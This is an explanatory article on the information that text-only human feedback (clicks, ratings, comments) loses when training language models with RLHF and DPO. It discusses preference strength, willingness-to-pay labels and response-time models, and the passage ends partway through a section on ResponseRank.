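# What text feedback misses about human preferences

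## How models learn from text feedback and what can be lost

Text feedback consists of the clicks, ratings and written comments that people leave on text. Developers use it as their main evidence for teaching AI systems what people want. For example, someone reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one, presses a thumbs-down button, or types a complaint. The developer gathers thousands of these judgements and trains the system on them. The method became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022, and chatbot developers still use it alongside newer methods.

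A click on the preferred answer doesn't record how much the person liked it. It also doesn't show whether they hesitated, skimmed, winced at the tone, or applied a standard of tact they could not have written down. Researchers have tried to recover some of this information from response times, eye movements, voices, faces and bodily measurements such as heart rate. How much these signals can add depends on where in the training process the information is lost.

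### From one click to a trained model

The standard process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system produces something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score is easy to define for a board game but not for a polite letter, so developers first build a scorer from human judgements.

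Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, treats the three-step method behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe that method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then compared answers that the model had produced to about 33,000 prompts, indicating which they preferred.

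Suppose someone asks for help declining a wedding invitation. Answer A is short and warm. Answer B is longer, correct and a little stiff. The contractor clicks A, which adds one record to the data set: the prompt, the two answers, and the contractor's choice.

From such records the developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, connects the numbers to the clicks:

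P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 95% if it is three. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the clicks people made more probable. The penalty for each record is −log P(winner over loser). This is 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points above the loser and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below, so most of the learning comes from pairs the model ranks wrongly.

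The same formula follows from a theory of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers mostly assume "noisily rational" choice, where the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × U). U is what the option is worth to the person, and β is how consistently the person acts on that worth. With two options, this reduces to Bradley–Terry, with the reward equal to β × U. Clicks can determine only this product, not β and U separately. If people choose A 88 times in 100, the reward model puts A two points ahead, whether A is modestly better to careful judges or hugely better to distracted ones.

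In the last step, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves far from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. The reward model completely replaces human judgment here, so nothing else can supply the preferences it failed to learn from the comparisons.

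Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the method works, and even a click with no explanation evidently conveys a lot about what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

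*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but bases an answer's reward on how much more likely the model is to produce it than the starting model was. Because DPO still learns from the comparisons, anything they leave out is also missing from its training.

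RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers reward correct answers, which a program can often check. For open-ended work, they increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one before the results are combined into a single score. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons and rubrics are the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists. AI judges also supply many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that these synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and synthetic data in current models is not public. None of these methods recovers what a click omits, such as the reader's hesitation, which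 an AI judge working from the same text can't observe either.

### Three meanings of "text alone"

People who complain that AI systems learn from "text alone" conflate three separate facts about training. The first is what is being judged, which may be a written answer, a spoken reply or a picture. The second is the form of the judgement, which may be words and clicks or may include a tone of voice. The third is the reward model's input, which in ordinary RLHF is only the text of the prompt and the answer.

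What people judge, how their judgement is recorded and what the reward model takes as input can vary independently. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users several pictures and learns from which one they select, so users judge images but their feedback is still a click. A laboratory could record the gaze of people reading chatbot answers and then fit a reward model that has no input for gaze. That model would be text-only even though the recorded data were not, and a better eye tracker would not change what it learns. The term "text-only feedback" is best kept for clicks, ratings or written comments on text, with no record of timing, behaviour, voice, face or body.

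### Preferences, values and signals

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another in a given situation. A value is a standard that the person would endorse on reflection. Preferences are evidence of values, but sometimes poor evidence. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary digital assistant that handles a teacher's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant infers from the teacher's past refusals that it should refuse this request too. The teacher would have granted it, because care for the student outweighs the rule in a case this serious.

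Choices also reflect social pressure, impulse and addiction, which nobody would call values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out such influences, for instance by excluding choices that people make under addiction. Somebody then has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences alone cannot settle that.

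Much of the field has nonetheless used "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hegemann and colleagues, found that 82% of 94 papers on AI value alignment treated preferences as a stand-in for values. The reviewers started from four highly cited papers, collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and had two people annotate each paper they kept. Only 9% of the papers based values on principles, and 79% never defined or described values.

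The 82% figure is fairly reliable for that sample, since the annotators agreed in about 86% of cases on the question of preferences or principles. The 79% figure is less reliable because they agreed in only 75% of cases on whether a paper defined values, which is not far above chance given how lopsided the answers were. The sample is also skewed. Its four starting papers include the InstructGPT paper and other founding works on learning from human feedback, and papers that cite those were likely to discuss preferences. The review therefore describes the habit of one influential research tradition up to 2024.

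Affect is what a person feels. Psychologists commonly describe it by arousal (how activated the person is) and valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). Affect may not match preference. For example, a reader may find a frank medical answer upsetting and still prefer it to a soothing one.

A signal is any measurable trace that varies with a preference, a value or a feeling. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a choice or a comment. Implicit feedback is evidence of a judgement that the person did not intend as feedback. Lambert's examples include time on a page, closing a tab and asking the model the same question again. He warns that developers may use such measures without asking how the measures interact with the setting they come from. Hegemann and colleagues also point out that logs record that a programmer accepted a suggested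 line of code, but cannot alone establish why.

### Four ways to lose a signal

Some information about people's preferences is lost because nobody records it. A man reads a chatbot's recipe, scrolls back three times to find the oven temperature, and then presses thumbs-up because the dish sounds good. The database stores only the thumbs-up, although his scrolling was observable and would have revealed a fault in the layout. The remedy is to log more signals, such as timing, gaze or voice.

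In other cases, the feedback format could not record what people thought. A woman comparing two hotel descriptions thinks "A, but only just, and B if we bring the children", but the form lets her choose only A or B. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, argue that a pairwise comparison records neither the strength of a preference nor the reason for it, and does not let people separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. They analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant sourced claims, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. People also often distinguished what the system should do by default from what it should do if asked.

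Those answers averaged 40 words and came from English-speaking crowdworkers, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed, so the percentages are approximate. The paper's claim that binary comparisons cannot capture the distinction between "by default" and "if requested" is also slightly too strong. It is true of a single comparison, but the reward model takes the prompt as input, so a large set of comparisons, some with the request in the prompt and some without, could teach it that people want different things in the two cases. The reasons behind a choice are harder to recover from comparisons, since several reasons can produce the same pattern of choices.

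Losses caused by the feedback format are often easy to fix by adding a scale, a "tie" button or a box for conditions. But these additions help only if training uses the information they collect. Lambert notes that some early projects collected comparisons on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and then reduced each to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

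People also leave out preferences they could put into words. When a waiter asks about the meal, a diner who disliked it may say it was fine because honesty seems rude or not worth the trouble, and then never come back. Chatbot users skip the comment box for similar reasons. Asking better questions can help, and so can looking at what people do next.

Finally, people cannot put some of their preferences into words. Someone may read two drafts of a condolence letter and know at once that one sounds wrong, but be unable to explain why. Tacit norms, the shared standards that people apply reliably without being able to state them in full, work like this. More room for comments does not help in such a case, and a written rubric will miss whatever nobody can write down. Clicks may work rather well, because if the reader consistently picks the right draft, a reward model can learn the pattern from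 those choices without anyone describing it. Lambert traces the appeal of RLHF partly to the "often inexpressible nature" of what individuals prefer. A loss that comes from having to put preferences into words is therefore not necessarily a loss from text-only feedback in general.

By contrast, nothing is lost when a person has no settled preference to report. Someone asked to choose between two logos for a company they have never heard of will click on one, but may well click on the other a week later. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than holding them ready-made, and in this case the person has little to construct one from. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. There is no hidden preference for an instrument to recover, though it might detect the wavering, which is useful for giving the click less weight.

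A single puzzling click could fit any of these cases, but two follow-ups can narrow them down. The first is to ask the person why they made that choice. A ready answer suggests that the form had no room for their reason or that they had kept it to themselves. If they have no answer, the second is to repeat the choice some days later with new examples of the same kind. Consistent choices suggest that the person has a standard they can't state. Inconsistent choices suggest that they have no settled preference, although they might also have found the options nearly equal or changed their mind.

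### Three tests for a new signal

That a signal is measurable says little about whether it is worth collecting. Three tests sort this out, and they get harder.

A signal passes the test of new information if it provides information that the text and the click do not. Suppose several people read the same two answers and click the same one. If later questioning shows that those who hesitated cared less about the result, then hesitation provides new information. Sighs would add nothing if they only tracked the length of the answer, since that can be measured from the text.

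A signal passes the test of prediction if adding it improves forecasts of people's choices over a strong text-only baseline, on people and prompts new to the model. A fair baseline is a reward model built on a capable language model, with access to the prompt, both answers and any written comment. Almost any measurement will improve on a weak baseline, but the improvement may vanish when a better text model replaces it.

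A signal such as heart rate or gaze improves training if people judge the resulting system to be better than one trained in the same way without the signal. Success at predicting people's choices does not guarantee this, because in the last step of RLHF the reward model scores answers that no human has read, so there is no heart rate or gaze to measure. The signal has to help earlier, by changing how much weight each comparison gets or by training the reward model to detect something in the text itself. If the signal mainly reflects the reader's mood that afternoon, it may help predict that reader's next click without improving the trained system. When the judges in the final comparison only click on the text they prefer, the evaluation has the same gaps as the training data. To find out whether the signal filled those gaps, experimenters also have to ask the judges for reasons, or return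 later to see what people did with the answers.

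## How strongly people prefer one answer

An ordinal preference ranks options without measuring the distances between them, so a person may prefer the first to the second slightly or strongly. A cardinal preference includes those distances, on a scale where a gap of five is worth as much as five gaps of one. Preference strength, meaning how much more a person wants one option than another, is cardinal, but a click on the better of two answers records only their order.

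Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" rank preferences by strength, but they don't show how many slight improvements would make up for one significant one. Developers have collected such grades for years. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind Meta's Llama 2 turned four grades into hand-picked margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each margin is how far above the losing answer the reward model should score the winning one.

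### Why order alone can pick the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no training method can make up for missing information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, and a model that has to stay close to its starting version can't improve on all of them, so gains on some prompts come with losses on others. Whether such a trade is worth making depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, but a click records only which answer someone preferred.

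Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO training run to see whether such trades happen. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be due to ordinary failure to generalise rather than a forced trade.

Their worked example has three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Suppose the medical correction is worth 100 and each style gain is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counted wins would release B, even though A is better overall by 100 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 99.6.

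Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poetry prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and wants the first model, while the other cares more about poetry and wants the second. Their clicks are identical, so any algorithm that learns only from clicks returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more clicks doesn't help, because their clicks would still be identical.

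The theorem implies that no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best available model for every possible set of developer preferences. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training goes wrong. If most improvements are of similar size, counting wins works well, which may be part of why InstructGPT did so well on clicks alone. The proof also assumes that every click correctly shows which answer the person prefers. Real people are inconsistent, which may offer a way around the theorem.

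### What win rates can recover

If people choose A over B 95 times in 100, but C over D only 60 times, they presumably prefer A to B more strongly than C to D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4 points. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, confirm that if one person's choices follow the model, and that person judges every pair many times, the fitted rewards recover the person's utilities up to a constant. In that case, we could infer from the clicks how strongly the person prefers one answer to another.

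Preference data sets rarely have that much repetition. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the data typically include only one judgement of each pair, so the win rate is either 0% or 100%. A reward model can partly compensate for this by generalising across similar pairs, since thousands of people may each have judged a pair in which one answer was ruder than the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that ordinary RLHF depends entirely on this generalisation to learn how strong a preference is.

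Pooling people's choices doesn't show how strongly they prefer an answer when nearly everyone chooses the same way. People will almost always pick a clean text over a copy with an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry then assigns both improvements about the same importance, because a win rate measures how reliably people notice a difference and act on it.

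Even if the model described exactly how people choose, large gaps would be nearly impossible to measure, because the worse answer would win only about once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of 10 points and about once in 485 million at a gap of 20. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) formally show that, for every known method that learns from rankings alone, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Accurate ratings of the gap remove that exponential growth. Their experiments used ratings from an AI judge, so they don't test whether people can supply accurate ones.

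Win rates are also hard to compare across prompts, because they can't separate how much better an answer is from how consistently people choose it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that this consistency varies from prompt to prompt. A vague request, for example, can lower the win rate even if the better answer matters just as much. Standard methods still assume the same sensitivity to reward for all examples, as *MixDPO* (2026) observes. Win rates are therefore a poor guide to strength of preference when developers trade off one prompt against another, which is when they most need to know it.

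### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking people directly how strong their preferences are. They use a measure from economics called willingness to pay. Their labelers ranked two answers, then typed the most they would willingly spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. For part of the data, labelers instead used a scale on which a reference improvement counted as 1.

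Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that pricing took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the better answer explained common data structures and the worse one was only the error message "#NAME?". A pair with a low value (0.13) contained two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

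The reward model then learns to match the amounts. For a pair with stated amount w, its penalty is (r(better) − r(worse) − w)², so it must predict the size of the gap as well as the direction. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method selects the best available model, provided the amounts reflect what the improvements are really worth.

On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer people preferred. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information. However, the comparison favours their method because they trained only the first model to minimise this error. Squared-error training also pulls uncertain predictions towards zero, which can reduce the error even if the amounts are mostly noise. A fairer comparison would rescale the second model's rewards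 to fit the amounts.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human grades of preference strength. They took reward models that used hand-set adjustments for strength, then fitted cut-offs to translate reward gaps into grades. The best of these came within one grade of the human label in 49% of 448 held-out cases, compared with 72.5% for a model that learned the rewards and cut-offs together. Strength is therefore partly predictable from the text, but fitting cut-offs to a finished reward model doesn't fully recover it.

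It is harder to tell whether training on strength produces a system that people prefer. Whitfill and Slocum's most direct evidence comes from a miniature experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge each model as a whole. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.27% of the time, against 83.29% for training on choices. The whole difference came from 48 trials in which the two methods disagreed. "Training" here meant adjusting a single number, the mix between the two models, and the researchers had expanded this version because its pilot looked promising, which tends to exaggerate a result. The experiment is good evidence that the problem in the theorem occurs with real people, but weaker evidence about full-scale training.

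They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on their data, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that fits the amounts.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, on pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
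| Same, on pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, since the model trained on amounts does worse on style and better on what labelers thought important. But neither model ranks held-out pairs much better than chance, and the Arena-Hard gain is proportionally large only because the base is very low; the increase is about two points. The two models scored within half a point of each other on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. None of these measures is based on people comparing new answers from the finished models.

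Results also depend on how training uses the strength of each preference. Khorasani and colleagues added fixed margins for graded strength to DPO, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with plain DPO on 54.75% of 800 prompts. When they also estimated a separate scale for each prompt and corrected for answer length, the figure rose to 65.31%. Another reward model judged the answers, so these results don't establish that people would notice the improvement.

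### Whether the numbers can be trusted

The labelers' payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economists' finding that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration would matter only if it were uneven, because doubling every amount leaves the ranking of models unchanged. If labelers name generous sums for worthy-sounding medical answers and realistic ones for jokes, the trained model will sacrifice too much quality on jokes to improve medical answers. Labelers are also pricing answers to other people's questions, and it is hard for someone who won't take a drug to say what a correct dosage is worth. For future work, Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving labelers a fixed budget to divide among prompts, so that a high amount for one prompt would at least leave less for the others.

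There were only five labelers, and only one of them priced each pair in the training data. On a small shared set, their agreement was about 67%. The model therefore has little basis for distinguishing an answer's worth from the quirks of the labeler who priced it.

Even with many more labelers, five dollars might matter little to one and a lot to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. They can accept that because their goal is to serve one preference, the developer's, which the labelers only help to measure.

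Strength of preference matters more to a developer who wants to satisfy a whole population. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A by 1 point, and 30% prefer B by 3 points. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins about 53% of single comparisons, although B is better on average by 0.2 points. A would also win about 53% if everyone preferred it by 0.1 points. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that identical comparisons can come from populations with different best answers, even with one prompt and two responses.

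Gölz and colleagues calculate how severe this problem can be when each user supplies one comparison. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let β measure how closely choices follow them. No method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best achievable average utility, which is one fifth when β is 10. Ratings of preference strength could distinguish the two populations, but only if one point means the same thing to everyone.

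It also matters whether people would make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) for preferences they had first called "slight" and 73.9% (34 of 46) for those they had called "much better".

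Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every mismatch was a reversal. With so few cases, the difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance, but Khorasani and colleagues found a similar difference in a much larger check. They predicted one annotator's choice from the other annotators' choices, using only pairs on which the others agreed. The prediction was right 96.35% of the time when the others' stated preferences were weak and every time when they were stronger.

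Both checks suggest that stated strength contains information that a bare choice lacks, but they don't show what that information is. "Much better" may mean that the difference matters a great deal or only that the person is sure of it, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. The memory researchers treated strength as a sign of reliability and kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. This gives cleaner data but discards every mild preference.

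Ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly someone prefers an answer because their format only asks which answer is better. Someone who chooses the safer of two medical answers could also rate the strength of that preference with a number, or write that the other answer might have killed somebody, and either would still be text-only feedback. Indirect measures such as response time, which *ResponseRank* uses as a proxy for strength, therefore need to be compared with simply asking people.

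## Hesitation and response time

Hesitation is the time a person spends undecided after taking in the options. A website can't measure it directly, but it can measure response time, which runs from when the options appear to when the person answers. This includes reading, deciding, moving the mouse and any interruptions. Logging response time adds almost no overhead and no extra work for labelers, but text-only feedback leaves it out.

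Psychologists have found that people tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. If this holds for chatbot answers, response time could show how strong a labeler's preference is, which a click doesn't record. But slow choices have other causes too. Suppose a labeler takes 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a drug dose. She may be nearly indifferent, or she may need to do a calculation to see which dose is dangerous. She may read slowly, or have been interrupted. She may be a cautious person who wants to be sure before choosing. Or she may have known her choice at once but been reluctant to give it, as people sometimes are with questions about politics or religion.

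A labeler may take a long time to choose because she is nearly indifferent, finds the comparison difficult, reads slowly, is cautious, is distracted, or is reluctant to choose. Of these causes, only near-indifference implies a weak preference. If the comparison was difficult because one response had an error that was hard to find, she may have a very strong preference once she finds it. Comparing each labeler's times with her own usual pace removes some of the effect of slow reading and caution, and discarding extremely long times removes some distractions. Difficulty and reluctance are harder to detect because both can produce an ordinary-looking delay, so someone would have to ask the labeler why she took so long.

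### The drift-diffusion model

Most attempts to infer preferences from response times start with the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's 1978 work on memory. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience.

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, with random jitter along the way. If it reaches an upper threshold, b, the person chooses A. If it reaches the lower threshold, −b, the person chooses B. The drift, v, is the utility difference, meaning how much more A is worth to the person than B, and it is negative if B is worth more. A cautious person has a higher b, because they require more evidence before they choose. Two formulas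 follow:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is zero, the mean time is b². Time is in arbitrary units, scaled to the size of the jitter. With b = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Utility difference v | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
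| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices hardly change between v = 2 and v = 4, but the mean time halves. If an observer initially thinks the two values equally likely, seeing one click on A makes v = 4 only 1.02 times as likely as v = 2. A decision time of 0.25 makes it 1.6 times as likely, and a time of 0.6 makes v = 2 about five times as likely as v = 4. A single decision time is much more informative than the click here, although it is still noisy because the jitter makes some easy decisions slow and some hard ones fast.

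Without decision times, we have only the first formula, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv. Choices then determine only the product bv, so they can't separate a strong preference (high v) from a cautious chooser (high b). Someone with b = 1 and v = 2 picks A 98.2% of the time, and so does someone with b = 2 and v = 1, but their mean decision times are 0.48 and 1.93. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/b. For the second person, we know bv = 2 from the choices and v/b = 0.5 from the ratio, so v = 1.

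The model also predicts that when a person chooses between the same two options repeatedly, their slow choices are as likely to favour the better option as their fast ones. Slow choices are less reliable across a whole data set only because people choose slowly more often when the options are close in value.

A weak point of the model is the assumption that v measures how much better A is. Echenique and colleagues note that the model also describes someone who learns about the quality of two options from noisy signals and stops when waiting longer isn't worthwhile. In that case, v also depends on how easily the person can see the difference. A labeler notices a misspelt first word at once but may need a minute to notice a misplaced decimal point in a dose. Judging by her response times, she would seem to care more about the spelling. Win rates have the same flaw, and adding response times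 doesn't correct it.

### What times can add if the model holds

Economists have proved a more general result about response times that doesn't require the drift-diffusion model. They assume that the difference in utility between two options, A and B, varies from moment to moment around its true value, and that people choose faster when the momentary difference is larger. Without response times, even a clear majority of choices for A doesn't prove that a person prefers A on average. The person might slightly favour A on 60 occasions out of 100 and strongly favour B on the other 40.

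Response times let us count how many times the person had chosen A and B by each possible deadline. If A isn't behind B at any deadline, the person must like A at least as much as B on average. This is because early choices come from large momentary differences between how much the person likes each option. If A is never behind, differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B, so the average can't favour B. This holds whatever the shape of the random variation. If that variation is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. If it also follows the same distribution for every pair, we can use response times to predict how often the person would choose each option.

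The deadline test is inconclusive if B leads among the fastest choices and A overtakes it later. It also requires many repetitions of the same choice, which chatbot developers almost never have.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used the ratio of average choice to average time to find a person's favourite option when there is limited time to question them. In an online shop, for example, people skip most products, so one more skip provides little information. If they skip a product instantly, they probably want it less than one they considered for a while. The method calculates the ratio for each pair of options and fits a single utility function to all the ratios.

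In the analysis, response times help most when preferences are strong. When preferences are weak, choices already vary enough to be informative, and the mean time hardly changes. In the table above, it falls only from 1.00 to 0.92 as v rises from 0 to 0.5. The researchers also used three data sets of human choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using times reduced the chance of picking the wrong favourite in all three data sets. However, the simulated participants obeyed the model exactly, so the results don't establish how well the method works on real people. The researchers warned that crowdworkers' attention wanders, which makes their times less reliable.

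Reward models pose a further problem. In most preference data, each pair of answers has only one judgement, so there is no average time for a pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a second model to predict the mean time from the content of the pair. The obvious next step would be to divide by the prediction, but then any error in predicted time passes straight into the reward. They avoid this with a different penalty for each comparison:

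(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, T is the measured time, t is the predicted mean time, r₀ is a rough estimate of the reward gap from choices alone, and r is the gap that training adjusts. Suppose t is 10% too high and r₀ is 10% too low. Simple division would make the reward gap about 9% too small, but this penalty makes it only about 0.9% too small. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two errors, so the time model can be fairly crude.

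Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward functions, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method removes this growth. Under their formulas with b = 1, if every pair has a utility difference of 2, a method that uses only choices needs about 7 times as many comparisons as theirs to reach the same precision. At a difference of 4, it needs about 186 times as many. Their method's advantage is therefore greatest for pairs on which nearly everyone clicks the same way.

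The experiments agreed with the theory, but all of them used simulated response times. The most realistic one used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images with their written prompts. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. Sawarni and colleagues also acknowledge that the time people need to take in the options is often roughly constant for pictures but may depend on the text in language tasks.

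### Populations that disagree

Sawarni and colleagues assume that all labelers share the same reward function. Echenique and colleagues drop that assumption and aim to find the average preference of a population when each labeler is anonymous and may judge only one pair.

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, with v = +1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with v = −2. The average utility difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But with b = 1, the first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second chooses it 1.8% of the time. A therefore wins about 54% of the comparisons, and ranking the answers by clicks alone would wrongly put A first.

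Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't help, because the result is +0.07 / 0.65 = +0.11, which still favours A. The ratio gives people influence in proportion to how long they take to decide. The people who prefer B care twice as much, but they decide faster, so they get less influence. A person's average choice equals v times their mean decision time, divided by b. With b = 1, the first group contributes 0.6 × 1 × 0.76 = 0.46 in favour of A, and the second contributes 0.4 × 2 × 0.48 = 0.39 in favour of B.

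Echenique and colleagues instead give each choice a weight that depends on its response time. With b = 1, a choice made in 0.25 time units has a weight of about 3, one made in 0.5 units about 1, and one made in 1 unit about 0.16. By 2 units, the weight is almost zero. They calculate the weights with a formula that has infinitely many terms, chosen so that a person's weighted choices average to exactly v, whatever v is. If the model holds, the population average is then the true −0.2, and B wins. With enough data, this removes the loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues calculated for methods that use only choices.

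Large weights on fast choices are risky in practice. Under the model with b = 1, a decision in 0.05 time units is extremely rare and gets a weight of about 19. But in a real labeling job, some people click without reading. A few of them could outweigh many careful labelers, because the method would treat their haste as strong feeling. Developers would have to remove such clicks first, and the result could then depend heavily on the cutoff they chose.

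The weights also require a value for the threshold b. Echenique and colleagues estimate it mainly from the shortest times in the data, assuming that everyone has the same threshold. They show that if thresholds differ, the estimate settles at the lowest one. Suppose half of the labelers have b = 0.5 and the other half have b = 1. The method will use 0.5 for everyone, and a cautious labeler with a true utility difference of 1 will count as roughly 0.1, so the preferences of cautious people will almost disappear from the average. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as people using different interfaces, but this doesn't help with differences within a group.

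Response time is also hard to interpret because it includes reading time. If everyone takes the same fixed time to read before starting to decide, a modified method can estimate that time and subtract it. Echenique and colleagues leave variable reading time for future work, but reading time varies a great deal when people compare chatbot answers.

Echenique and colleagues' test on human data involved no language models. It used 13,793 choices from a published experiment in which 98 people repeatedly chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the estimates to get a target. Then they treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the target from random samples.

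The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimate gives money and delay the same relative importance as the target does. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993–0.994, while estimates that also used response times reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. Adding response times cut the angle between estimate and target from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This suggests that real response times contain usable information about a mixed population, but choices alone were already close, and comparing two sums and a date involves very little reading.

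### Real response times on chatbot answers

*ResponseRank* describes a method with weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of comparable judgements, such as those by one labeler on texts of similar length. If she decided one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the method treats the first preference as stronger, without assuming how much stronger. The reward model then learns to give both winners a higher reward than the losers, and to make the gap larger for the faster comparison. For reward gaps s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), training makes the following probability as large as possible:

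exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

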